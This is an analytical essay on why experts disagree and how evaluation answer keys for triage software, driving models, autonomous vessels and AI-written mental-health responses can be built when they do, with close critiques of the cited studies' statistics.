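Scores against such a key also need careful interpretation. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in the first round, Team Chiron added rules to its robots based on interviews with three emergency-medicine experts. Correct assessments rose from 14 to 53 percent of those possible. Most of the gain came from the robots attempting 95 percent of assessments, up from 31 percent. Their accuracy on the assessments they attempted rose only from 46 to 56 percent.

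A second contest uses the records of real trauma patients. In one task, software must divide beds, blood, ventilators, surgery and evacuation places among 50 to 250 patients in a simulated disaster. DARPA's *Data Competition Rules* (2026) assume that patients needed whatever treatment they received in the hospital to survive, and that nobody could have saved those who died. Some assumption is necessary because, as the rules acknowledge, the effect of any other treatment is unknowable. But treating the care patients received as the care they needed makes the original clinicians' decisions part of the ground truth. If a surgeon operated on a patient whom a colleague would have monitored instead, the patient dies in the simulation when the software chooses monitoring.

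The score is the number of patients saved divided by the most that could have been saved with the available resources. Every savable patient counts equally, whether they need only a bed or also a ventilator and three units of blood. Many medics might endorse that principle, but the contest doesn't measure whether they would choose the same patients.

### When clinicians override the protocol

The Swedish ambulance protocol explicitly lets nurses use their own judgment. The nurse calculates a score from the patient's vital signs, mobility and any injury, then checks a list of warning symptoms, and takes the more urgent of the two results. A nurse who still thinks the patient is sicker than that result suggests can raise the triage level.

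Deshayes and colleagues told the nurses that there were no predetermined correct answers. At least one nurse raised the protocol's urgency level in 25 of the 30 cases. In one case 16 of the 34 nurses raised it, and in another 20 did, so the nurses were split almost evenly on whether the protocol's answer was urgent enough. Some of them had reached different levels before deciding whether to raise them, so they were not all overriding the same answer.

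Without these overrides, the nurses would have disagreed almost as much, with an alpha of 0.62 instead of 0.60. They had already differed over how to apply the protocol, including how to judge how well a patient could move. In one case, that judgment alone split them between high and low urgency.

Physicians on an American telephone line overrode software more often. In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (2026), nurses used the software to advise callers and referred some calls to an emergency physician. The physicians agreed with the software in 56 percent of 15,196 calls, chose less urgent care in 34 percent and chose more urgent care in 10 percent. The nurses may have referred the calls they found doubtful, so the physicians would probably have agreed more often across all calls.

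High agreement under a protocol is useful to hospitals because a patient should get the same triage level whichever clinician assesses them. But the protocol may have produced the agreement, so it is weaker support for a developer's claim that software shares clinicians' intuition. To find out, researchers would have to ask clinicians to sort the same patients without the protocol and measure how much agreement remained.

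## Why do experts disagree, and do they agree with themselves?

Air traffic controllers have more freedom than nurses following a triage protocol. In en-route airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports, controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, but they can usually choose which aircraft to move and how. This makes their work a good test of self-consistency, or how often a person makes the same judgment when shown the same case again.

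### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reported an experiment on whether 16 professional controllers would accept advice from software more readily if it matched their own strategies. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) explains that half of the "software" advice consisted of solutions that the same controller had produced a few weeks earlier.

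All 16 participants worked at Shannon in Ireland. Twelve were active en-route controllers, three were trainees near the end of their on-the-job training, and one worked in a control tower. They averaged only 2.5 years of experience. In the first week, each handled 16 two-minute scenes in a simulator by telling aircraft to turn or change speed. Every scene contained a planned conflict, meaning two aircraft that would come too close unless the controller acted. The researchers made the 16 scenes from four originals, rotating each into four versions and renaming the exit points so that the controllers would not recognize the repeats.

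In the fourth week, the controllers returned to the simulator, and a supposed automated adviser proposed a solution to each conflict. Half the proposals replayed the controller's own solution, and half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one. They said afterward they had not recognized any of the solutions as their own.

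They rejected 25 percent of their own solutions (64 of 256) and 43 percent of their colleagues'. (The total implies that each controller saw 16 of their own solutions, although the thesis describes only eight, perhaps because they went through the set twice.)

Controllers who rejected a solution did not necessarily think it was wrong. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn told controllers that each proposal would resolve the conflict but might not be the best way to do so, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Controllers accepted 75 percent of all proposals in busy scenes but only 57 percent in quieter ones, perhaps because they had more time to think of an alternative. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the advice they counted as a controller's own was a composite of several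 earlier solutions.

That follow-up looked for reasons for the rejections by studying 14 new participants in Sweden. One possibility was that controllers distrusted advice from software. The researchers gave five experienced controllers advice, attributing it sometimes to a human controller and sometimes to automation. The controllers rejected only one of 20 proposals, too few to show whether the source mattered, and some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Another possibility was that controllers couldn't see the reasoning behind the advice on the display. Nine trainees tried two displays, one with more information about the aircraft in the way, but accepted advice equally often with both. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's.

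These groups were too small to rule out either explanation. The researchers thought ordinary variation in how each person solves a conflict could have caused the original rejections. They also suspected they had misjudged what was characteristic of each controller's solutions.

### How often controllers repeated themselves

Westin examined this variation directly in the solutions that the 16 Shannon controllers and the 14 Swedish participants produced without advice. Each person faced the same conflict four times, and the Shannon controllers did so for each of four different conflicts.

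Few people repeated a solution in detail. In one Shannon conflict, 16 controllers produced 32 different solutions in 63 recorded attempts. Only one controller chose the same aircraft, the same kind of instruction and the same direction of change in at least three of four attempts.

Westin therefore also compared the solutions in broader terms. One measure was whether the controller's first instruction sent an aircraft in front of the other or behind it. Another was which aircraft ended up ahead. Sending A in front of B and sending B behind A are different choices by the first measure but the same by the second, because both put A ahead. Westin counted controllers as consistent if they made the same choice at least three times out of four.

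| Conflict | Consistent on in front or behind | Their choices | Consistent on which aircraft went ahead | Their choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon 1 | 8 of 16 | 7 in front, 1 behind | 15 of 16 | 15 to 0 |
| Shannon 2 | 10 of 16 | 10 in front, 0 behind | 7 of 16 | 6 to 1 |
| Shannon 3 | 12 of 16 | 7 in front, 5 behind | 13 of 16 | 11 to 2 |
| Shannon 4 | 13 of 16 | 13 in front, 0 behind | 16 of 16 | 16 to 0 |
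| Sweden | 11 of 14 | 4 in front, 7 behind | 8 of 14 | 7 to 1 |

Three out of four is a low threshold for consistency, since someone who decided by tossing a coin would meet it 62.5 percent of the time. At that rate, about 10 of 16 controllers, or 9 of 14, would look consistent by chance, and four of the ten counts in the table are no higher than that. The highest counts are also weak evidence of personal style, because when all 16 controllers put the same aircraft ahead, they were probably responding to the conflict itself.

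The Swedish results allow a better comparison. *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) reports that six of the 14 participants chose the same option, in front or behind, all four times, five did so three times, and three chose each option twice. By those counts, two choices by the same person matched 68 percent of the time, while two choices by different people matched 50 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. The participants had individual preferences but followed them loosely.

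Controllers who were consistent about which aircraft should go ahead largely agreed on the choice, but differed on how to bring it about. In 55 of the 59 instances where a controller was consistent, the controller favored the same aircraft as most other consistent controllers. Westin's summary, "Controllers were consistent but did not agree," is therefore too strong on this question.

Participants also described their own behavior inaccurately. When the researchers showed the Swedish group a picture of the conflict and asked how they would solve it, four said they would send one particular aircraft behind the other. Nobody proposed the reverse, although they had just done that in about a third of their solutions.

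The simulator may have exaggerated the inconsistency. It ran at two or four times normal speed and did not allow altitude changes, which en-route controllers commonly use. It also had an unfamiliar display that marked safe and unsafe headings, which may have prompted people to try solutions they would not otherwise have considered.

Self-consistency was also limited in a very different task, recognizing techniques of social influence. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), the average Krippendorff's alpha between experts' own earlier and later labels was 0.51, compared with about 0.4 between different experts. Non-experts were less consistent, with 0.39 for their own labels and 0.29 between different people. Raters may have changed some of their labels because they learned from the practice they gained in between.

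Inconsistency can make people appear to disagree even when they have the same preference. Suppose two controllers both prefer to pass behind, and each does so 75 percent of the time. Their choices will match only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A researcher who showed each of them the conflict once might conclude that they had different views.

### A stable difference in standards

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement that inconsistency can't explain. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses that four language models had written to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and ADHD. They first practiced together with the rating scales for 90 minutes. Then they separately scored each response on eight qualities from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written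 it.

Agreement was poor on all eight scales. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was highest for active listening, at 0.295, and lowest for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers," at 0.087. That scale measured how clear a response was about the limitations of AI. Rater A gave 170 responses a 4 on it, and rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of all 360 responses, so we would expect about 157 twos in any group of 170. The 163 twos in this group therefore mostly reflect C's habit of giving nearly everything the same mark, rather than the two psychiatrists seeing opposite things in the same responses.

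C explained this mark in an interview. C gave high scores only to responses that explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and was surprised by how few did. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Many responses met A's standard but not C's.

C's marks barely moved and averaged 2.1, compared with A's 3.8. If the disagreement had been noise, C's marks would have been sometimes above A's and sometimes below, and the differences would have tended to cancel out over hundreds of responses. Rating more responses would only measure the gap between their averages more precisely. A reader can also use C's explanation to predict how C would mark a new response, which would be impossible if the marks were random. The psychiatrists rated each response only once, so the study did not measure self-consistency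 directly, and C may have described the rule more neatly than they applied it. Still, C gave 92 percent of responses the same mark and would probably give most of them that mark again.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Alpha can be negative simply because some raters score higher overall than others. If one rater gave every response a 4 and another gave every response a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater's scores varied. Jafari and colleagues take the negative value to mean that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low, but it doesn't establish that. The interviews explain why the raters' overall levels differed.

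Their description of C as the strictest rater throughout has less support. They cite C's scores for potential harm, which averaged above 4.7, as evidence that C thought the responses more dangerous than the other psychiatrists did. But their methods section gives 5 as the best score on every scale. If that applied to the harm scales, C thought the responses safer than the others did.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

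Raters may split on a case because they are inconsistent or because they have different standards, and the split looks the same either way. The studies of driving, ships and triage suggest other causes too. Researchers can tell these causes apart with additional tests, which matters because training and discussion can remove some disagreements but not others.

**Inconsistency within one person** is worth checking first because it can look like any of the other causes. The test is to repeat cases in disguise. The Shannon researchers rotated the airspace, and the raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) saw the same pair of AI responses again after a long delay, in reverse order. If raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, there is no evidence that their views differ. Discussion won't resolve the disagreement, since neither person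 has a fixed position. Averaging several judgments from each person will reduce the problem. Practice may not help much, since alpha between experts in the social influence study rose only from 0.38 to 0.41 during the work.

**Different understandings of the question** are easier to fix. When asked what the automated car would do, some of the Delft specialists said what it should do. Researchers can detect this by asking each rater three separate questions: what will happen, what should happen and what would be acceptable. Clear wording and a few practice cases should remove most of this disagreement.

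**Different readings of the scene** are harder to notice, because raters seldom mention what they have assumed. One of the psychiatrists said that raters had to imagine the person receiving each response, and might imagine different people. A researcher can ask raters to describe the situation before they judge it, then supply the missing fact and ask again. If their answers converge, they had been judging different situations. But people in real life may not have that fact. A driver approaching a pothole can't tell how deep it is, so raters who know the depth may agree more than drivers would.

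**Vague thresholds** cause disagreement between people who see the same scene and want the same thing. Two deck officers may agree on turning early but disagree about what distance counts as early. To find each officer's threshold, a researcher could bring another ship closer one mile at a time, keeping everything else fixed, until the officer says that a turn would no longer be early.

Anchored scales can give raters a common threshold by attaching an agreed example to each score or category. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends including borderline examples, especially cases experts initially disagreed on. This helped two of the FluidTest raters, but deck officers might not accept a common distance threshold, since most of those surveyed opposed fixed numbers.

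Some disagreement comes from **different strictness**, which researchers can detect by comparing raters' averages over the same cases. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new rater marked 66.7 percent of items as stigmatizing, while two returning raters marked 30.0 and 24.7 percent. Even if all three had ranked the items in the same order, the new rater would have disagreed with each of the others on more than a third of the items. The BMW experts also tended to be stricter than other drivers.

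Researchers can reduce differences in strictness by using anchored scales or by showing raters how their averages compare. They can also subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores, which corrects for an examiner who always marks a point too low. This wouldn't have worked for rater C's boundaries scores, because they varied so little that almost nothing would have been left to compare.

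**Different weights on goals** can divide raters even when they agree on the facts and what the terms mean. Psychiatrist A always asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B also counted a safe response as a failure if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. Forced trade-offs reveal such differences. In the cyclist scene, a researcher could state the chance of meeting oncoming traffic and lengthen the wait until each rater would pass. A rater who would pass after one minute gives delay more weight relative to risk than one who would wait ten minutes.

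Discussion can change how people weigh considerations by drawing attention to consequences they had overlooked. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it can do much more, and warn that experts who talk for long enough may conform without being persuaded. Overriding a nurse's triage level or a colleague's view of the cyclist may likewise settle a case without changing anyone's mind.

They are probably right about weights, but they also call the disagreement over boundaries irreducible, and much of it was avoidable. The scale combined a question of fact (whether the response reminded the user that it came from an AI) with a question of value (whether it needed to). Any careful reader can check for the reminder, so if the researchers had asked about it separately, A and C would probably have agreed on nearly every response and differed only on how much the reminder matters. A low score can therefore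 have several causes. C's 2s looked like strictness, but they came from a specific reading of a vague scale and expressed a concern for users whose circumstances the AI could not know.

### Do experts in some fields agree more than in others?

Westin cites work by Shanteau and colleagues indicating that experts often disagree with each other but tend to be more consistent with themselves. Westin adds that both kinds of agreement may be especially low in fields with no accepted best answer, such as air traffic control.

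The figures for driving, ships and triage can't test this idea, because researchers asked different questions about different mixes of cases. A fair test would ask experts in each field comparable questions. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) comes fairly close, although all its fields are medical. Experts judged whether AI-written answers stated, contradicted or did not address particular claims. Alpha was 0.75 for sepsis, 0.52 for cardiology, 0.23 for neuroimmunology and 0.20 for immunology.

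These differences are large, given that the experts only had to decide what an answer said, not how to treat a patient. But they may not reflect differences between the specialties. Some answers may have been more clearly written than others, and alpha also depends on how often each label applies. The immunology figure comes from only 16 claims, so a few different judgments could have changed it considerably.

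## What can serve as the correct answer when experts disagree?

A developer who scores a system against experts needs an answer key, even for cases on which the experts disagree. The developer can use one expert's answers, take a majority vote, or have the experts or a senior colleague settle each case (adjudication). The developer can also drop the contested cases, accept every answer that experts find reasonable, or keep the full distribution of their judgments. This choice can greatly change the system's score.

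### Five experts and 100 scenes

Suppose five experts decide whether an automated car should wait or pass in each of 100 scenes. They all agree on 60 scenes and split three to two on the other 40. System A always gives the majority's answer. System B gives the experts' answer on the 60 unanimous scenes but the minority's answer on the other 40.

| Answer key | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One particular expert | 60–100% (average 84%) | 60–100% (average 76%) |
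| Majority vote | 100% | 60% |
| Adjudication of contested scenes | 60–100% | 60–100% |
| Contested scenes dropped | 100% | 100% |
| Both answers accepted on contested scenes | 100% | 100% |
| Credit for the share of experts who agree | 84% | 76% |

Scoring against the majority vote makes B look far worse than A, although two experts back each of B's 40 "wrong" answers. A matches a randomly chosen expert on all 60 unanimous scenes and, on average, three-fifths of the other 40. That is 84 percent overall, the highest rate possible for a system that gives one answer per scene. B matches a random expert on 76 percent of scenes, which is as often as two experts drawn from the panel would agree with each other.

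Using one expert costs less than using several, and it gives the answer key a consistent standard if the expert is self-consistent. But the key then includes that person's habits and mistakes, with no other expert's answers to reveal them. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, but it records a three-to-two split the same way as a unanimous vote. It can also produce a set of answers that no single expert would give, since different people may form the majority in each scene.

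Adjudication works well for correcting errors, such as a rater missing a cyclist at the edge of the picture. It is less useful when raters weigh risk and delay differently, because the final answer may depend on who is senior or who argues longest. Dropping the contested scenes leaves a dependable answer key, but it covers only the easier scenes.

When five experts split three to two, accepting both answers is fair if both are sensible, but it is a serious mistake if the three think the other two's choice is dangerous. We can't tell which is the case from the experts' first choices alone.

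The full distribution of expert answers keeps the most information, and anyone can calculate a majority key from it later. But it takes more than five experts to estimate the split on a scene accurately, and a distribution alone doesn't determine whether a system has passed. Scoring an answer by the share of experts who chose it also doesn't reward a system for reproducing their disagreement. On contested scenes where experts split 60 to 40, a system that chose the minority answer 40 percent of the time would match a random expert only 52 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if it always chose the majority answer.

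Evaluators can avoid this problem if the system states probabilities. Suppose 60 percent of experts would wait. A system that puts the chance of an expert waiting at 60 percent has an average squared error of 0.24, while one that puts it at 100 percent has an error of 0.40. The first error is lower because the 60 percent estimate reflects the disagreement among experts.

### Would another panel give the same answers?

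A majority key also depends on who happened to be on the panel. If opinion across a profession divides 60 to 40 on some scene, a fresh panel of three returns the majority view only when at least two of its members hold it:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

So a panel of three gives the profession's minority view more than a third of the time. Two separate panels of three would agree on only 54 percent of such scenes, so a developer who repeated the labeling with a new panel would see nearly half of these answers change. Adding experts helps slowly. A panel of five gives the majority view 68 percent of the time and a panel of 11 gives it 75 percent of the time, but reaching 95 percent takes about 65 experts.

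Even a unanimous panel is weaker evidence of agreement across the profession than it seems. If a fifth of the profession disagrees with the usual answer, a panel of five will still agree on it about a third of the time. Some of the 60 "easy" scenes in the example may therefore also be contested.

### Relying on one annotator

The test in *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on one person's judgment. The researchers, from the University of Michigan, NVIDIA and Fudan University, wanted to know whether automated scoring of driving agrees with human preferences. Each of their 1,166 test items pairs a human driver's path with an alternative path through the same scene. In 663 pairs, one path strays from the center of its lane but makes more progress than the other. In the remaining 503, both paths score perfectly on everything except progress, and the human driver's path is slower.

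The paper's main author chose the better path in each test pair and discarded pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. The author refined a written guideline while labeling, and a later check confirmed that the labels followed it. The author counts as a domain expert in the paper because of more than five years of research on autonomous driving, not because of experience examining drivers.

The annotator preferred the human driver's path in 91.7 percent of the pairs involving lane position and 60.4 percent of the pairs that differed only in progress. Song and colleagues take the second figure as a sign of ambiguity, but it only shows how one person's answers varied between scenes. Someone who was certain about every pair could still prefer the slower path in 60 percent of them. To measure ambiguity, the researchers would have needed a second annotator to judge the same pairs, or at least the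 same annotator to judge some of them again.

The trained model matched the annotator on 76 percent of the test pairs, so software can learn a good deal about one researcher's preferences. How close the model came to human performance is unclear, because nobody knows how often another researcher or a driving examiner would have matched the same labels. Always choosing the human driver's path would have matched 78 percent of them, which shows how lopsided the labels were. The model couldn't apply that rule because its input didn't identify which path was the human's.

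### Dropping the ambiguous pairs

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, thought that many of these pairs still had no clear answer. In a typical example, both paths were safe, and the car either crept forward or stayed still. They argued that forcing a preference in such cases adds noise to the test and could teach a model arbitrary preferences. They therefore removed 304 pairs by hand, leaving 862. (They also describe the original labels as GPT-4's work, verified by humans, which conflicts with *DriveCritic*'s own account.)

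On the remaining pairs, their system matched the labels 82.83 percent of the time, compared with 76.33 percent for the earlier model. The new system uses a model that interprets images and text to select the driving rules that matter in a scene, then calculates a score from those rules.

Judging by the published numbers, the filter seems to have done more than remove noise. In the original test, the human driver's path was the correct answer for 912 pairs. Sun, Xie and colleagues also tested a simple measure that picks whichever path is closer to the recorded one, which in these pairs is always the human's. It was right on 608 of the 862 pairs left after filtering (70.53 percent). The number of pairs in which the human's path was correct therefore fell by 304, exactly the number of pairs removed, so the annotator must have preferred the human's path in every removed pair.

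If the pairs had been ambiguous in both directions, the filter should have removed some with each answer. There were also exactly 304 pairs in which the paths differed only in progress and the annotator preferred the human's slower path. Most likely, the filter removed all of these and kept the 199 in which the annotator preferred the faster path. This would fit the researchers' criteria for keeping a pair, under which "better progress" is a clear advantage.

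If that is what happened, the faster path is now the correct answer in every remaining pair that differs only in progress. A system therefore gets no credit on those pairs for choosing the slower path when that is more sensible, which is an important part of driving. The higher score is still evidence that the new system handles the remaining pairs better than the old one. But the new system's 82.83 percent represents 714 correct answers out of 862. Its score on the original 1,166 pairs could be anywhere from 61 to 87 percent, depending on how it would have done on the other 304.

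Researchers can avoid forcing a preference on a contested pair by removing it, or by labeling it a tie and accepting either path. They can also publish results with and without the contested pairs, and count how many of each answer they removed.

### Discussing until everyone agrees

*PlanContext* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used consensus to check an answer key rather than to create it. The benchmark shows driving software the same scene twice with different navigation instructions. Sometimes the car should follow the new instruction, for instance by taking a side road it can reach within two seconds. In other cases it should carry on because the turn is still some way ahead, doesn't exist or is already behind it. Written rules define a set of valid behaviors for each case, so the car doesn't have to reproduce one recorded path.

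After finalizing the rules, the team asked three reviewers with backgrounds in autonomous driving to classify a random sample of 500 cases and judge how each of 23 driving models had handled them, for a total of 11,500 model results. The reviewers first worked independently, without seeing the automated verdicts, then discussed their judgments until they reached a consensus. Their consensus differed from the rules on the type of case in 3 of the 500 cases, and on about 0.7 percent of the model results.

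This is good evidence that the rules do what their authors intended in most of the sampled cases. It reveals little about how much the reviewers agreed, because the paper doesn't report their judgments from before the discussion. The final error rate would be the same whether they agreed on nearly everything from the start or two of them regularly persuaded the third.

The researchers had also kept only cases with clear evidence about what the car should do. The car should turn if it can reach the side road within two seconds, and wait if the road is 4.5 to 8 seconds away. They left out roads between two and 4.5 seconds away, where sensible drivers might well disagree about when to begin the turn.

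The sample was also small for some categories. More than half of the benchmark's 9,561 cases involve a turn that doesn't exist. Only 334 involve a side road that the car should take now, so a random sample of 500 would include about 17 of them. Yet success on those cases counts as much toward the benchmark's main score as success on all the cases in which the car should ignore or delay a turn. The paper doesn't report the reviewers' corrections by category. If all of the roughly 80 corrected results came from the 17 cases, the rules would have been wrong on about a fifth of the results there. That is unlikely, but the overall error rate doesn't rule it out.

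### Acceptable and best maneuvers in a harbor

Another approach is to ask directly whether an action is acceptable. For example, the *CoLT-Drive* reviewers listed every acceptable action, and Sun, Xie and colleagues collected a separate set of judgments on whether a driver's behavior was reasonable in the circumstances. Their annotators accepted a car that crossed a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck, but rejected one that stayed in the opposite lane too long.

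Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, asked about both acceptable and best actions. They were testing software that chooses a safe action when a small autonomous vessel meets something unusual, until a remote operator takes over. Their 40 harbor scenes showed a flag warning of divers, a person in the water, a fire, or a sign such as "keep out," with ten scenes of each. An image generator added the fires and signs to real photographs.

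Each picture showed up to 15 numbered paths, and the vessel could also stay where it was. At least 11 raters judged each scene, marking every option they considered acceptable and choosing one as the best. The researchers counted an option as acceptable if at least 60 percent of raters accepted it. They also allowed up to three "best" options per scene. Each had to be acceptable, with first-choice votes from at least a quarter of the raters and at least half as many votes as the leading option.

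| How the vessel chose | In the acceptable set | In the best set |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring AI model | 0.68 (0.52–0.80) | 0.48 (0.33–0.63) |
| Always stay in place | 0.45 (0.31–0.60) | 0.38 (0.24–0.53) |
| Always go furthest to starboard | 0.50 (0.35–0.65) | 0.13 (0.05–0.26) |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. The highest-scoring model was GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, which is now an old model. It made an acceptable choice in 27 of the 40 scenes and one of the best choices in 19. Staying in place was an acceptable choice in 18 scenes and one of the best in 15.

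A single answer key would have hidden the difference between acceptable options and the best ones. Going to starboard was acceptable in half the scenes but among the best options in only five. In the ten scenes with a diver flag, it was acceptable in seven and never among the best, while the leading model's choice was acceptable in six and among the best in two. In those scenes, the simple rule of going to starboard might satisfy a developer who wants the vessel to avoid unreasonable behavior for half a minute, but it should not satisfy one who wants the vessel to act as people would prefer.

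The evidence that the model beats the simple rules is modest. Their intervals for acceptable choices overlap, and the model made the best choice in only four more scenes than the rule of staying in place. It was also the best of 21 model settings on the same 40 scenes, so part of its lead may be luck. GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting made acceptable choices in only 55 percent of scenes.

It is also unclear whose judgment the model matched. Neither the paper nor the project page by Christensen and colleagues specifies whether the "human raters" were mariners, students or members of the public. Five people, three of them with no boating experience, took part in a separate trial of handing control to a remote operator, but nothing identifies them as the raters. The score of 0.68 therefore can't be treated as a measure of agreement with expert seafarers.

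The paper also gives no statistic for how much the raters agreed. Its thresholds allow a lot of disagreement. With 11 raters, an option needed seven acceptances to count as "acceptable", so four people could object to it. An option could be one of the "best" with only three first-choice votes. Christensen and colleagues could address much of this by publishing the vote count for every option, which would also show whether the model's 13 unacceptable choices narrowly missed the threshold or nearly everyone rejected them.

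### Does a test need a single correct answer?

There are good reasons to want a single correct answer. Some safety limits should not depend on a vote, and a car that drives into a pedestrian has failed even if a rater approves. Regulators usually have to decide whether a system passes or fails. Other people need to predict what a vehicle will do, which is why the UK Supreme Court preferred a definite rule about which ship must keep clear. Researchers can't compare two systems fairly if they score each against different answers.

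A test can rule out some actions without ranking the rest. The harbor software did this before any rater saw a picture, by removing paths that left the water or passed too close to its edge. The vessel could therefore avoid hitting the quay even if raters disagreed about the best path.

EPDMS, the driving score that *DriveCritic* examines, makes a similar distinction. It multiplies the results for safety rules, such as avoiding collisions the car would cause and staying on the road, so one complete failure brings the whole score to zero. It then averages qualities such as progress and comfort, where a weakness in one costs only some points. In symbols:

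EPDMS = (product of the safety results) × (weighted average of the other qualities)

Human driving gives some support for this division. Song and colleagues drew their test pairs from recorded scenes in which, they report, trained drivers averaged 1.00 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction, and 0.97 for obeying traffic lights. The drivers averaged only 0.87 for lane keeping, which EPDMS includes among the averaged qualities. A car fails the lane-keeping rule if it is more than half a meter from the center of its lane for over two seconds, and these drivers often had a good reason, such as passing a stopped vehicle. A fixed answer therefore fits collisions much better than lane position.

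Even rules that seem absolute may need exceptions. Sun, Xie and colleagues instruct their system to always count collision checks, but they allow it to question the rules on driving direction and staying within the normal driving area, for instance in a construction zone. Someone still has to decide which rules the system may question, and experts may disagree about that too.

Regulation can also set definite requirements without prescribing one maneuver. Christensen and colleagues quote a draft international code under which an autonomous ship that leaves its intended operating conditions must "enter a predefined fallback state" and notify its operator. A person must be able to take control immediately. An inspector can check these requirements, but the fallback requirement doesn't specify whether the ship should stop or steer away. Christensen and colleagues note that stopping is sometimes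 impossible and can increase the danger.

Researchers need a fixed answer key to compare systems, but the key can accept more than one answer for each case. *PlanContext* accepts any path in its valid set, and still found statistically significant differences in 193 of 253 comparisons between pairs of models. This approach loses some detail, because two systems that always give acceptable answers will tie. Researchers can then collect preferences between the tied systems and report them separately from the safety result.

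The hardest part is deciding how many objections should rule an action out. With five experts, a developer could reject any action that even one of them considers dangerous, but the most cautious expert might then rule out both waiting behind the cyclist and passing. If rejecting an action took three objections, the developer could accept one that two experts consider dangerous.

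## What happens when rules are drawn from experts who disagree?

Developers can also ask experts for general rules instead of answers to particular cases. Rule elicitation means turning what experts say or choose into explicit rules that a system can follow or an evaluator can use as a test. A single rule can cover thousands of scenes that no panel will see. But if experts dispute the rule, using it applies one side's opinion to all of those scenes.

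### Writing driving rules by hand

*AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that chooses driving actions from 35 hand-written rules. The program takes a list of facts about the scene, such as the car's speed and the objects in its lane, and looks for actions that fit them. Image-recognition software would supply these facts. Each action has default conditions and exceptions. For example, if there is an obstacle within 20 meters that the car can steer around but can't drive over, the car moves to the left lane unless that lane isn't clear. The program also prints the chain of reasons behind each decision.

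The five computer scientists behind the prototype say its decisions "will always be correct, provided the system modeling and system inputs are correct." This is logically sound, because a program that applies rules without error reaches only conclusions that follow from them. But correct modeling requires that a correct set of rules exists and that the researchers have found it. They took their rules from driving manuals, recorded driving scenes and their "own commonsense knowledge of driving," and another team might have written different ones.

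Several of the rules depend on judgments that people may not share. The program must identify which objects a car can drive over, yet NVIDIA's reviewers often disagreed about potholes and broken glass. It needs a "reasonable speed" for each kind of location, which it compares with the posted limit. When several actions are possible, it must determine which is best.

Under one of the rules, the car changes lanes when it is behind a slow vehicle, unless the other lanes are blocked. With only that rule, the car would cross the double yellow lines to pass the cyclist. A more cautious rule writer would add an exception for double yellow lines, and the car would wait. The two programs would do opposite things, even though both would be free of logical errors and could explain every decision.

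Kothawade and colleagues report that their program chose correctly in every case they tried where a machine-learning system had failed. They don't mention any judges from outside the team, so this mainly shows that the program did what they wanted. The printed reasons are still an advantage, because an examiner who objects to a decision can find the rule that produced it.

### Rulebooks and priorities

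Rules often conflict, so a developer also has to decide which ones matter most. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used. In a rulebook, each rule is a formula that scores how badly a drive violates it, with 0 meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. The rulebook also ranks the rules by priority, but it can leave two rules unranked.

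One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-priority rule less. Censi and colleagues work through an example in which a car with an obstacle in its lane has four possible paths.

| Rule | A: stop | B: pass closely, in lane | C: cross the lane line | D: cross it, longer path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't get blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep clear of the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
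| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the path short | Shortest | Second | Third | Longest |

Suppose the rulebook ranks blockage first and path length last, with clearance and lane keeping in the middle and unranked against each other. Path A is worst because it alone violates the top rule. C beats D because they tie on the other three rules and C is shorter. But the rulebook doesn't determine whether B or C is better, because B is worse than C on clearance but better on lane keeping, and neither rule outranks the other.

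Ranking clearance above lane keeping orders the paths C, D, B, A, from best to worst. The opposite ranking gives B, C, D, A. When the researchers ran both versions in planning software, the car crossed the lane line under the first ranking and stayed in its lane under the second. The unranked version is still useful because it eliminates A and D, leaving a small set of acceptable paths, B and C, that no other path beats.

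Four rules form six pairs. In general, each of n rules can be paired with n − 1 others, and counting them this way includes every pair twice, so the number of possible priority judgments is:

n(n − 1) / 2

nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules, which makes 105 pairs. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, or 19,900 pairs. They propose sorting the rules into about a dozen priority groups, which leaves only 66 pairs of groups to rank, plus any choices within the groups.

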